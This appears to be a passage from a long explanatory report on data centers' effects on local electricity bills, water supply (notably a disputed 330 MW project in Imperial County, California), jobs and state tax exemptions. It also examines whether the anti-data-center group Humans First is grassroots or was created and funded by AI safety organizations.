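The effect on residents' bills also depends on where the utility gets its power. A good tariff can protect residents from most of the cost that data centers add if the utility owns its plants. If it buys power in a market such as PJM's, residents are exposed to the regional price even with an excellent local contract.

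Comparing bills from before and after the data center opened is unreliable. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that recovery from the 2024 winter storms alone costs the average household customer of Central Maine Power about $20 a month, and someone comparing bills carelessly could attribute a cost like that to a data center. The utility's next rate case is a better check, because it should show what the data center has paid and what it has cost to serve.

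Whether a data center is inside a town usually has little effect on the energy and capacity parts of the town's electricity bills. Zhou and colleagues modeled the same 5,000 MW of demand at six locations in Texas. After the model added the necessary power plants and transmission lines, the average wholesale price rose by $4.10 to $4.60 per MWh at every location. A town that turns a data center away avoids the noise and diesel generators, but if the developer builds elsewhere on the same grid, its households will still pay much the same for power. The protesters in Kenilworth, which is in PJM's territory, would probably save more from a change in PJM's auction rules than from stopping the data center on their border.

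## How much water do data centers use?

Data centers use less than 1% of the country's fresh water, but one large site can use as much as several thousand people do. A town that rejects a data center may still help pay for the center's electricity, but it won't have to supply the center's water, because few utilities can afford to pump water very far.

The best-documented dispute is in Imperial County, California, where about 50 people protested on 18 July. Opponents there cite a figure of 260 million gallons of Colorado River water a year, slightly less than the developer asked for.

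### How cooling uses water

Servers need cooling because chips slow down or fail when they get too hot. In evaporative cooling, equipment sprays water into the air or over coils, and the water carries heat away as it evaporates, as sweat does. Water use rises in summer, according to WAMC's *California’s thirsty data centers* (2026).

Water withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, an aquifer or a pipe, and consumption is the part that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Households consume little, since most of their water goes down a drain and back to a river through a treatment plant. Public water systems withdraw about 35,400 million gallons a day, of which 4,219 million, or 12%, is consumed, according to figures in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers' demands on those systems. An evaporative cooling system consumes most of the water it takes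 and sends the salty remainder to the sewer.

A closed-loop system reuses the liquid that carries heat out of the building, but other equipment still has to release that heat outdoors. If that equipment is a cooling tower, the site evaporates water, so a developer can keep a promise of "closed-loop cooling" and still use a lot of water. Fans and air-cooled chillers avoid the evaporation but need more electricity, especially in hot weather.

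Using more electricity often means using more water to generate it. Many gas and nuclear plants evaporate water for cooling, and the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water to evaporation. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, puts this indirect use at about 12 times the water data centers use directly. At that ratio, a data center that stopped using cooling water but needed 8.3% more electricity would save no water overall, because 8.3% of 12 is about 1. The ratio is a national average, though, and solar panels and wind turbines use almost no water. A desert town may also reasonably prefer that a power plant in a wetter place use the water.

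### The request in Imperial County

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, a company run by the lawyer and developer Sebastian Rucci, wants to build a 330 MW data center beside the city of Imperial. The Imperial Valley's only fresh water comes from the Colorado River through canals run by a public utility, the Imperial Irrigation District (IID).

Rucci's company, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, sued IID for water in June 2026. Its *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief* contains three slightly different amounts and mostly uses acre-feet. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, enough to cover an acre of land one foot deep.

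| What the figure measures | Acre-feet a year | Million gallons a year | Gallons a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average use of a neighboring farm | 804 | 262 | 717,000 |
| The company's daily estimate for cooling | 840 | 274 | 750,000 |
| The company's request to IID | 880 | 287 | 786,000 |

The 260 million gallons that opponents cite matches the past use of the farm, which the company controls and has offered to stop irrigating. The company asked IID for about 10% more, or 880 acre-feet a year. In its application, it equated that amount with 750,000 gallons a day, which is about 840 acre-feet a year.

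Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kWh of heat, so a 330 MW data center running at full power would have to evaporate roughly 3 million gallons a day to remove all its heat that way. The company estimates that it needs 750,000 gallons a day, a quarter of that amount. This may be right if the servers run well below full power or if air-cooled equipment removes much of the heat, but air cooling is least efficient in heat like Imperial County's in July.

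The 880 acre-feet requested is a tiny share (0.028%) of the 3.1 million acre-feet IID has rights to each year. About 97% of IID's water goes to farms. IID has reserved some water for new industry and other non-farm projects, and the request is a larger share (4.7%) of the 18,620 acre-feet still available from that reserve.

The data center's water use also looks larger when compared with household use. KPBS's *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River* (2026) equated 260 million gallons with the yearly needs of 7,300 county residents. In April, KPBS (2026) had equated 750,000 gallons a day with the use of about 6,000 residents. The comparisons assume about 98 and 125 gallons per person per day. At those rates, the full request would supply about 6,000 to 8,000 people. The city of Imperial has just over 22,000 residents, according to KPBS (2025),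 so the data center would use about as much water as a third of the city's residents.

### The developer's account

For months, Rucci promised not to use any water from the Colorado River. The company planned to buy treated wastewater from the cities of Imperial and El Centro. It says it offered to pay for upgrades to both cities' treatment plants and to send the surplus to the Salton Sea, a large lake that is drying up. By the company's own account, both cities had backed out by mid-December 2025. El Centro said it had never made an agreement with any developer. KPBS reported that in February 2026, Rucci's law firm was still writing that the project "does not touch a single drop of the Colorado River". The company says it was then trying to revive the deals.

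In April, the company applied to IID for river water and offered to leave the 160-acre farm dry in exchange. Rucci called this "zero impact", according to TechRadar's *A 330 MW data center wanted to buy a farm*. Leaving the farm dry would offset most of the river water the data center would use, but not all of it. The farm has used an average of 804 acre-feet a year, and IID allotted it 734 in 2025, so the company would need another 76 to 146 acre-feet. It expects to get them from two smaller parcels, the larger of which is out of service.

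Some irrigation water drains from fields into the Salton Sea, whereas a cooling tower evaporates most of its water. The exchange could therefore leave the river almost unaffected but slightly reduce the flow into the sea.

IID refused the request on 1 May, citing a rule that restricts new connections where a city supply is within reach. Its letter noted a city water main within 300 feet of the site and didn't mention drought. IID wrote that the city of Imperial could apply for more water if it needed it to serve the project, but the city was already in court trying to stop the project. The company argues that the rule covers small parcels and doesn't apply to untreated water for industrial cooling.

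The project has since lost a county approval it needed. In April, a lawyer for the county had advised that county rules left officials no discretion over the project, so California's environmental review law didn't apply (Imperial County Planning & Development Services, *Appeal #25-0004 & Appeal #25-0005*, 2026). In September, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt ruled that officials had illegally shielded the complex from review (Suzuki, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*, 2026). The county must now complete a review of the whole project before approving it.

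The county's temporary halt on data centers also failed in court. Supervisors had extended it in July by ten and a half months, but a judge ordered them to set it aside because their findings didn't meet state law requirements, Imperial County (2026) announced in August. The county was working on a replacement in late September, according to Dodd's *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (2026). The company's suit for river water was still pending on 12 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026).

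### National estimates

Researchers rarely have meter readings for every data center, so they usually estimate how much electricity data centers use and multiply it by the water that each type of cooling needs per kilowatt-hour. For indirect use, they multiply the electricity by the water that power plants need per kilowatt-hour. An error in the electricity estimate or in the water figures makes the total wrong.

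TheWaterNetwork's *Data Centers and Water* (2026), a report for the water industry, puts data centers' direct water use at 17 billion to 20 billion gallons a year and cites projections of 38 billion to 73 billion by 2028. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, gave the local news site Lookout a higher figure for current use, about 39 billion gallons a year, citing the market research firm Bluefield. The estimates probably cover different years and facilities.

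Counting the water used by power plants makes the total about ten times larger. TheWaterNetwork gives a figure of roughly 264 billion gallons for North American AI data centers in 2025. A document on the Nevada Legislature's website puts data centers' share of the nation's fresh water at about 0.2% in 2023. That figure almost certainly includes power plants, because on-site cooling alone would be about a tenth of it. The document also cites an estimate of 25 billion gallons of direct and indirect use in Texas, or 0.4% of the state's water use.

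The share also depends on whether one counts water withdrawn or water consumed. Twenty billion gallons a year is about 55 million gallons a day, or 0.15% of what public water systems withdraw. If cooling evaporates nearly all of that water, it is 1.3% of what the systems' customers consume.

Boender admitted that billions of gallons "sounds absolutely crazy" but said a comparison with other large users could surprise people. The Nevada document lists 59 billion gallons a year for semiconductor factories, 533 billion for food and beverage companies and 2,500 billion for leaks from water utilities' pipes. The comparison with leaks is slightly unfair, since much of that water soaks into the ground instead of evaporating.

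Lookout also repeated a claim that alfalfa in the Imperial Valley alone uses more than 800 billion gallons a year, which is almost certainly too high. The Imperial Irrigation District's full entitlement is about 1,010 billion gallons a year, and it transfers roughly a fifth of that to users outside the valley. That leaves about 815 billion for all the valley's crops and households, so the 800 billion figure probably refers to all farming there. The industry's point still holds, because those farms use about 20 times Bluefield's figure for all US data centers.

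These comparisons are a good answer to the claim that data centers are draining the country's water. They are less useful to a town considering a data center, because it can't use water that leaks from pipes in another state.

### Why a small share can still matter

Data centers use a relatively small share of water nationally but can use a significant amount locally, according to *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief for the Pacific Institute, a water research group. Most on-site cooling water comes from public systems, according to *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), a presentation to Vermont legislators. A public system has a fixed number of wells, pipes and treatment plants, and often has little spare capacity.

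A utility also needs enough capacity for its busiest day, which usually comes in hot weather, when people water their lawns and cooling towers evaporate the most water. A data center with a modest yearly total can therefore use up a town's spare capacity in August. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, estimate that data centers could need 697 million to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity nationwide through 2030, Lookout reported. New York City supplies an average of about 1,000 million gallons a day. Bluefield's figure of 39 billion gallons a year averages 107 million a day. Some of the difference between the Riverside and Bluefield figures is expected growth, and some is the extra capacity that utilities need for hot days.

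A newspaper reported that a hyperscale data center planned for Oracle in the desert of Doña Ana County, New Mexico, would need a million gallons of water a day. That would have added less than 1% to Bluefield's national total, but it equals the daily use of 8,000 to 10,000 people at the Imperial County rates. After the report, Oracle announced that it would generate its electricity with fuel cells instead of gas turbines, which need far more water. It now says the data center and fuel cells will together use about 11 million gallons of non-potable water, recycled in closed loops, according to WNYC's *Worries over water as a giant data center moves*. The earlier plan would have used that much in 11 days.

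The change suggests that public pressure can save a lot of water, and that the original design called for far more than necessary. Many residents remain skeptical, mainly because of how the project was presented to them, and the changing numbers probably added to their doubts. A total is also hard to interpret without a time period, since filling the loops once with 11 million gallons is very different from using that much every month.

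A Guardian analysis cited by KPBS found that most new data centers are planned for land in drought. Francesca Dominici, a professor of biostatistics at Harvard, told Kubersky that companies look for cheap land and quick approval and are "not looking at the water issues at all." Her claim is too sweeping, given Oracle's redesign, but Imperial County did approve its project before the water issues were settled.

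### What residents aren't told

The county's supervisors approved the merger of five lots for the data center on 7 April without knowing where its water would come from. By then, both cities had backed out of supplying wastewater, and the company had not yet applied to IID. The conditions for the merger required the developer to provide water that met government standards "upon further development".

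To judge a proposal, residents need to know the source of the water, the most the site could use on a hot day, and how much of it would return to the sewer. They also need the cooling design and the expected electricity load to check the developer's estimate. Often they get only a yearly total in gallons, which doesn't include any of this information. Nondisclosure agreements can keep even that total secret until late in the process.

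Government agencies don't reliably supply the missing data. ITIF points out that federal agencies deal with wastewater quality while states regulate water consumption. As a result, no federal agency has clear responsibility for tracking how much water data centers use. Indirect use is even harder to trace because a data center on the grid draws power from many plants, some in other river basins.

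The review that the judge ordered should give Imperial County's residents much of this information if the developer goes ahead. Where state law doesn't require a review, a town can make disclosure a condition of rezoning and write a daily limit on water use into the development agreement, with a meter to enforce it.

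## Do data centers bring jobs and tax revenue?

Towns that accept a data center's noise and water use usually expect jobs and tax revenue in return. Most of the jobs are in construction and end when the building opens. The property tax can be substantial, but it goes to local governments. The state often gives up the sales tax on the equipment, so a data center can be a good deal for its county but a poor one for the state.

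### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

About 1,500 people work on a data center building in Virginia at the height of construction, which usually takes 12 to 18 months. A finished building of 250,000 square feet may need only about 50 full-time workers. Company representatives gave these figures to JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, for a 2024 study. About half of the 50 are contractors, such as electricians and security guards. Pay averages about $100,000 a year.

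Some warehouses have one worker per 650 square feet. At that density, a warehouse the size of the data center would employ about 385 people. The data center compares even less favorably by cost, because it takes $250 million to $325 million to build and equip, or at least $5 million per permanent worker, while a plain warehouse costs far less per square foot. JLARC also estimated that one of Virginia's smaller new data centers can draw as much power as a mid-sized car assembly plant, which usually employs well over a thousand people.

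A single data center almost always has fewer than 100 permanent jobs, and more often fewer than 50, according to *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study of Georgia's tax break. Large campuses employ more people because they have several buildings. The Maine project that Governor Mills defended promised 100 permanent jobs.

State legislators don't ask for many permanent jobs either. These are the usual minimums for a sales tax exemption in three states, with the Texas figures from the Texas Tribune (2026):

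| State | Investment required | Permanent jobs required | Investment per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | $150 million | 50 | $3 million |
| Georgia, counties with more than 50,000 people | $250 million | 25 | $10 million |
| Texas, more than 100,000 square feet | $200 million | 20 | $10 million |
| Texas, more than 250,000 square feet | $500 million | 40 | $12.5 million |

Some companies miss even these targets. By July 2026, the Texas comptroller's office had audited 20 of the 138 data centers with the exemption and found six in breach of its terms. At least four of the six hadn't created the required jobs. Companies in breach must repay the tax. But companies get the exemption from the start and have five years to meet its conditions, so Texas won't know for some time whether most of them have done so.

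### How a model turns 9,395 jobs into 31,502

Data center operators told Virginia they had 9,395 permanent jobs in fiscal year 2025. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) estimates another 22,107 jobs elsewhere in the economy, for a total of 31,502. The estimate of additional jobs comes from an input-output model, the usual basis for the industry's largest job claims.

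Such a model starts with a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. The analyst enters a data center's spending, and the model assigns it to suppliers, then to the suppliers' suppliers. The jobs at these firms are called "indirect". The wages these workers spend support "induced" jobs in shops and restaurants.

Each round of spending is smaller than the last because some of the money leaves the state. If 40 cents of every dollar stays each time, a dollar of local spending eventually becomes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about $1.67, in total spending. If 20 cents stays, the total is $1.25. The model then converts the spending into jobs, using the average number of workers each industry needs per dollar of sales.

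The share of data center spending that stays in a state is easy to overstate. JLARC found that about 68% of data centers' investment in Virginia went on equipment, most of it from companies in other states. About 20% went on construction, where most of the money probably stays in Virginia. Electricity is also a large part of data centers' running costs, and it supports few jobs per dollar. To account for this, Virginia's officials assumed in their model that electricity makes up 40% of what data centers buy.

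According to the report, officials made another adjustment by multiplying payroll by 66.67 to estimate data centers' total output, assuming that payroll is 15% of spending. The correct multiplier for 15% is 6.67. The 66.67 is probably a misprint, since the result of about 2.4 additional jobs per permanent job matches JLARC's separate analysis.

Input-output models also assume that workers are available. If an electrician leaves a housing project to wire a data center, the model counts a job at the data center but doesn't subtract one from housing. This error is larger during a construction boom than when many electricians are out of work.

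A large job total can also be misleading about how long the jobs will last. JLARC attributed 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia to the industry, but 59,000 of them depended on construction and only 4,400 were data center companies' own operating staff. Construction jobs may last for years if companies keep building, because workers can move from one site to the next. But a town with one data center has those jobs only while the center is being built, and some of the workers will come from elsewhere.

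A study that the Data Center Coalition commissioned from the accounting firm PwC found that data centers directly supported more than 103,000 jobs in Texas in 2024. That is over 300 jobs for each of the 335 data centers the Texas Tribune counted in the state, so many of the jobs must not involve running data centers. Some are presumably in construction.

### How the tax breaks work

A sales tax exemption lets a company buy servers, cooling systems and generators without paying it. Texas charges 6.25%, so the exemption saves a company $62.5 million on $1 billion of servers. Companies typically replace servers about every five years, and they save again each time. Texas also waives the tax on data centers' electricity.

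A county normally calculates property tax by multiplying a property's assessed value by its tax rate. Under a property tax abatement, the county agrees to charge less for a number of years. Some counties instead set a low rate for all computer equipment. JLARC calculated that the same $150 million of equipment would bring in $10.8 million in tax over five years in one part of Virginia and $0.4 million in another.

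The exemptions have become very expensive:

| State | Period | Sales tax forgone | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | fiscal 2025 | $1.94 billion, state and local | company reports, which the state did not check |
| Ohio | 2025 | nearly $1.6 billion state, $446 million local | state tax department |
| Texas | 2026 | at least $1.3 billion | comptroller's forecast |
| Georgia | fiscal 2025 | $474 million, state only | estimate for the state auditor |

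The Ohio figures are from Signal Akron. The state had forecast a cost of $136 million for 2025, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*. Texas also underestimated the cost of its exemption. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in April that the estimate for the 2027–2028 budget period was more than $3 billion, up from the $180 million the state comptroller had expected about three years earlier.

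Residents can rarely find out what a particular data center costs them. The Texas comptroller's office rejected the newspaper's request for figures on individual facilities, citing a law that protects competitive information. Virginia's tax department can't publish anything that would identify a company. At least 14 states don't disclose even the total cost of their subsidies, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). The paper is from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that wants states to repeal the subsidies.

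### The cost per job

The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) describes a "representative" complex of three buildings worth more than $2 billion, a composite based on a review of a few projects near Atlanta. Its property tax bill would be $33.6 million. Local governments would abate $5.9 million of that and collect about $27.8 million.

The sales tax estimate comes from another source, Walczak's paper for the National Taxpayers Union, *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*. The paper cites a model in which a $1 billion data center without an exemption would pay $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year and an average of $9.7 million a year after that. Doubling those amounts for a $2 billion complex gives about $291 million over ten years. At JLARC's figure of about 50 workers per building, the complex would have about 150 permanent jobs.

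| | Average per year | Per permanent job |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax forgone | $29.1 million | $194,000 |
| Property tax abated | $5.9 million | $39,000 |
| Total forgone | $35.0 million | $233,000 |
| Property tax collected | $27.8 million | $185,000 |

The forgone taxes per job come to more than twice the average worker's pay. The staffing figure is the weakest part of the estimate, since these buildings cost more than the ones JLARC described and may need more people. With 300 workers, the cost would be about $117,000 per job. The higher estimate seems about right given Virginia's statewide figures, since $1.94 billion divided by 9,395 jobs is about $207,000 per job in one year. Dividing by the 1,610 jobs operators added that year gives $1.2 million per job.

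This is a very expensive way to create permanent jobs, though a county may reasonably care more about the $27.8 million in property tax. That would cover 1.3% of the $2.22 billion budget that Potomac Local (2026) reported for Prince William County, Virginia, but nearly half the budget of a rural county that spent $60 million a year. Lynn McKee, who directs the commercial real estate program at Georgia State University, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data Surge* (2026), "These are not job generators — these are real estate tax generators." McKee thought it would be "stupid" to give much of that tax away.

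### Loudoun County

Loudoun County, near Washington, DC, has about half of Virginia's data centers and is the strongest evidence that they can benefit a community. Data centers provided 31% of the county's local tax revenue in fiscal 2023, according to JLARC. Two years later, the county administrator, Tim Hemstreet, said they provided 38% of general fund revenue, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025). Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners* quotes the county as saying that they generate almost half of its property tax revenue. These percentages are shares of different totals, so they don't contradict each other.

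Loudoun taxes data center equipment at $4.15 per $100 of value, compared with $0.805 for homes and other real estate, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The owner of $100 million worth of equipment therefore owes $4.15 million a year before depreciation. Officials say the money has allowed them to lower the real estate rate while paying for schools and other services. The small workforce also limits the county's costs, because 50 workers put few children in the schools and few cars on the roads.

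Other counties would struggle to copy Loudoun, which had a head start because internet companies built fiber-optic networks there in the 1990s. In the five Virginia counties with mature data center markets, the industry's share of local revenue ranged from less than 1% to Loudoun's 31%.

Prince William County is the most promising of the places trying to match Loudoun County's tax revenue from data centers. Data centers provided 7% of Prince William's local tax revenue in fiscal 2023, and in its proposed budget for fiscal 2027 the county projected $549.7 million from them, about 28% of general fund tax revenue. Potomac Local reported that the average homeowner's property tax would still rise by about $181, because home values had gone up and the tax rate had stayed the same.

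Relying on one industry is also risky. Loudoun created a fund in 2023 to protect its budget from swings in data center revenue, and Hemstreet proposed putting $47.7 million into it for fiscal 2026, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*.

Loudoun's success also depends partly on taxpayers in the rest of Virginia. The state tax department estimates that data center investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025 will produce $3.6 billion in local taxes over five years but only $1.7 billion in state taxes. Most of the sales tax that the exemption waives would have gone to the state.

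### Would the data centers have come anyway?

Kremer and other protesters say that residents are subsidizing wealthy companies. Whether tax breaks fit that description depends largely on how many data centers would have come without them, and estimates of that number vary widely.

JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies with Virginia's exemption would not have come to the state without it. A 2022 study in Georgia used that figure. Justice and Shepherd later obtained state records on 34 data centers and a national database of other projects, and built a statistical model that accounted for neighboring states' tax breaks. They estimated that the exemption was responsible for only 30% of construction in Georgia. The auditor's revised summary therefore credited the exemption with 8,505 construction jobs, down from 28,350, WSB-TV reported. The number of data centers was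 the same in both versions.

The Georgia estimate uses better data than the 2022 study, though it comes from one model of one state. It also fits better with other research. The W.E. Upjohn Institute, which studies employment, estimated in 2018 that 75% to 98% of companies receiving incentives would have made the same choice without them, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. However, JLARC pointed out that California and northern New Jersey have no exemption and relatively small data center markets. California also has expensive electricity, so its tax policy may not be the main reason its market is small.

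Suppose R is the other tax revenue that data centers generate, T is the sales tax the exemption waives, and p is the share of data centers that would come without the exemption. Governments collect R with the exemption and p × (R + T) without it, so the exemption raises revenue only if p is less than R ÷ (R + T).

In Virginia's five-year estimates, R is $5.35 billion and T is $3.23 billion, so the exemption breaks even if 62% of the data centers would have come anyway. It gains far more money than it loses if that share is only 10%, as Virginia assumes, but loses money overall if the share is 70%, as in Georgia. JLARC's figures for the state's share of the waived tax put the break-even point for the state's own budget at only about 42%. Both break-even points are probably too high, because Virginia's estimate of R leaves out local abatements and assumes that the exemption helps save existing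 jobs.

Nathan Jensen, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Texas Tribune that taxpayers would win if a state lost half the investment but taxed the rest in full. Applying the formula to Virginia's numbers shows that this is true for the state's budget but not for state and local governments combined.

An exemption saves a typical Virginia building about 4% to 5% of its initial cost, which could easily decide between two otherwise similar sites but is less likely to make up for a long wait for electricity. A county's abatement can influence the exact location even more, since a developer can often find similar land across the county line, but the state as a whole gains nothing when a project only moves between its counties.

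Virginia might lose many projects if it were the only state to end its exemption. If every state ended its exemption, companies would still need data centers and would probably build most of them. Each state can therefore have a good reason to keep its exemption, even though the exemptions together mostly subsidize construction that would have happened anyway.

### Is a sales tax exemption a subsidy?

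Walczak argues that exempting data center equipment from sales tax is ordinary tax policy. Forty-six states either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no general sales tax. Economists widely support such exemptions, because a tax on machinery becomes part of the price of the goods it produces, and customers may then pay sales tax on that price too. Walczak considers a server equivalent to a factory machine. On this view, states treat data centers slightly worse than factories, since most require data centers to promise jobs and investment first.

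This is a good argument against singling out data centers for a tax on their equipment. It also makes the number of jobs irrelevant, although legislators and companies have spent years using jobs to justify the exemptions. The Reason Foundation's *Texas’ data center tax exemptions are good tax policy* (2026) accepts this and defends the Texas exemption on grounds of consistency.

The argument does not justify a property tax abatement for one developer. "Corporate welfare" fairly describes an abatement for a company that had already chosen the site, but it is a much less fair description of a sales tax rule that also benefits factories.

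### Exemptions that states cut in 2026

Lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to repeal or restrict data center tax breaks, and eight states passed one, according to CBPP. Only Maine repealed all of its subsidies, and the change applies to data centers that begin operating on or after 1 August 2026 (Leddy, 2026, *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives*). Washington State ended its exemption for refurbished urban data centers in July, and its governor now wants to end its last exemption for new data centers (Robinson, 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks in $25 Million Boost*). Kentucky, by contrast, created an exemption in 2024 and expanded it in 2025.

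Virginia's senate wanted to repeal the state's exemption, but lawmakers compromised in June by keeping it and adding a tax on data centers' electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). The tax is 1.1 cents per kWh, capped at $600 million a year, the Miami Herald reported. The cap is less than a third of what the exemption cost in fiscal 2025.

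In Ohio, Governor Mike DeWine stopped granting the exemption to new applicants in May, despite warnings from business groups and labor unions that investment would go to other states, Fortune (2026) reported. Senate leaders later pulled a vote on shrinking it. Neither the pause nor the proposed cut would affect Amazon, Meta or Google, whose contracts exempt any data center they build in the state until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058 respectively, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). The pause could therefore give these companies an advantage over newcomers.

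Arizona may provide the best test of whether tax exemptions attract data centers. It has frozen its sales tax exemption until mid-2029, according to MultiState's *2026 Legislative Session Dates*. If developers keep starting projects there at the same pace, the exemption probably went to many projects that would have been built anyway. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because developers might be waiting for the exemption to return.

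## Is Humans First a grassroots movement?

Amy Kremer's critics on the right call Humans First astroturf, meaning a campaign that an organized interest created and funds to look like spontaneous citizen activism. The accusation matters a great deal to the group because Republicans have little reason to listen to Kremer unless she speaks for conservative voters. Who organized the July protests has no bearing on whether data centers raise bills or pay enough tax.

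The critics are right about who created Humans First. Its current funding is mostly unknown. The protesters reporters talked to on 18 July were local opponents of data centers who had their own reasons for protesting.

### The charge

Jordan Schachtel's essay in The Dossier, which David Sacks shared in March, is the fullest version of the charge. Schachtel argued that effective altruists have "a structural problem when it comes to conservative America", because conservatives distrust their organizations and their donors are Bay Area progressives. In his account, with Trump in the White House, they needed someone else to argue for regulating AI, so two CAIS employees set up a group with populist branding, didn't advertise where they worked, and recruited Joe Allen from Steve Bannon's *War Room*.

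Schachtel believes the real aim is censorship. Officials who decide whether an AI system is safe would also have to decide what counts as harm, and he expects them to use that power against conservatives. He is speculating about how regulators would behave, but the worry is reasonable. In its May letter, Humans First asked that the most powerful models require government approval, and an agency that can refuse to approve a model can probably also demand changes to the model's output.

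Sacks's post received more than 21 million views, according to NBC News. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI models and data centers, called the essay "troubling".

The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, calculated that the effective altruism movement had spent $5.9 billion in six years, and accused it of hiring six lobbyists and firms with Republican ties as "cover", the Washington Examiner reported. The $5.9 billion is a poor measure of spending on AI because it includes nonprofit grants in general, and effective altruists give a lot to causes such as preventing malaria.

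The group said the movement hires some Republicans while its staff, donors and policies remain "overwhelmingly Democratic". That fairly described parts of Humans First in March, but most of its staff now come from Trump's campaigns or the wider MAGA movement.

In June, Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, read the privacy policy on the Humans First website. According to Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, the policy showed that Humans First used Action Network, an organizing platform that markets itself as a tool for building progressive power. An established conservative group would be unlikely to choose this platform, but Humans First launched with experienced left-wing organizers, who may well have picked it before they left.

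Berrien also described the group's claim to be nonpartisan as a retreat from its "America First" position, but the group was nonpartisan in March and "America First" only from April.

### Who started it?

CAIS staff started Humans First. Incorporation records list CAIS staff as its first employees, according to a Fox News review quoted in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026), an article for the conservative site Townhall. A New York Times article reprinted by the Miami Herald also described the group as "spun out" of CAIS.

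It is less clear that anyone hid this. Jeremy Ornstein, a Humans First organizer who had worked for the climate group Sunrise Movement, told NBC News in March that CAIS had incubated Humans First and lent it money. But Schachtel complained that the group's website did not name the founders, so an ordinary visitor might not have known about them.

CAIS rejected the label of effective altruism, posting on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better." An organization can take a donor's money without sharing the donor's philosophy, but a conservative who knew where much of that money came from might understandably doubt the statement.

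Trying to persuade conservatives to support AI regulation isn't astroturfing in itself. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that, the day before the protests, a separate group called Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans. People can judge that campaign knowing what it is for. Humans First is a more awkward case because, although it admitted its origins when a reporter asked, describing itself as "grassroots conservatives" gives the impression that conservatives started it.

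In his essay, Schachtel accepted that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may have genuine doubts about AI, and wrote that the organizers of the wider coalition "harvested" these views rather than creating them. This concession weakens the word "fake" in the essay's title. If he is right, AI safety groups found conservatives who already agreed with them on some points and gave them an organization. Allen, who was using the slogan "Humans First" before his talks with CAIS, describes roughly the same thing happening to him.

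A movement can also outgrow its founders. Consultants set up the Tea Party Express, and plenty of ordinary people still went to its rallies.

### Who pays for it?

The only documented funding is the start-up loan from CAIS. Ornstein said in March that Humans First would repay it with donations from individuals who cared about safe and beneficial AI. Kremer told Transformer that Humans First had not repaid the loan by August, and that she planned to speed up fundraising over the following months to repay it. She declined to say how large the loan was, and Humans First didn't answer a question about whether it had other funders.

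Humans First is linked to effective altruist money through CAIS. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker rooted in effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, according to Transformer. The Dossier put the total at more than $12 million, perhaps because it counted a later grant. Most of the grant-maker's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who has invested in the AI company Anthropic.

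The Washington Examiner described how Humans First emerged from a CAIS project and wrote that "its early funding" came from Open Philanthropy. "Its" could refer to either organization. The grants described elsewhere went to CAIS, and nobody has documented one to Humans First.

Kremer denied any connection to Moskovitz. "We have not taken any money from him. I don't know who he is," she told the newspaper, adding that he hadn't donated to CAIS for several years. "Several" overstates the gap if CAIS was still receiving grants in late 2023 or early 2024. Her denial can be literally true without answering the critics' point that Moskovitz's money helped build the organization that then lent to hers. Money is hard to trace once it is in a nonprofit's accounts, so neither side can easily show whether any of the loan came from those grants.

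The size of the loan matters more than its source. If CAIS lent $50,000 and conservatives have since given $1 million, Humans First now depends mainly on its own supporters. If the loan was $1 million and donations have been small, CAIS is still funding the group, even if the two are legally separate. The loan's terms also matter. If CAIS can demand repayment at any time and Humans First has little cash, CAIS has influence over the group. If CAIS quietly forgives the debt, the loan is in effect a donation.

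Tax returns may clarify some of this. Humans First was incorporated in January 2026, so its first full return would normally be due in 2027. A full return shows how much a nonprofit owes on loans, but a charity can usually keep its donors' names out of the public version.

Schachtel has also accused the group of hypocrisy for attacking "Big AI" when Moskovitz's money indirectly supports the group. But its first campaign, a March pledge for politicians to refuse AI money, is evidence that it wasn't protecting his investments. According to Spitfire News, the pledge covered money from Anthropic and from anyone who had invested more than $150 million in the listed companies. A group working for Anthropic's investors would presumably have left Anthropic off the list.

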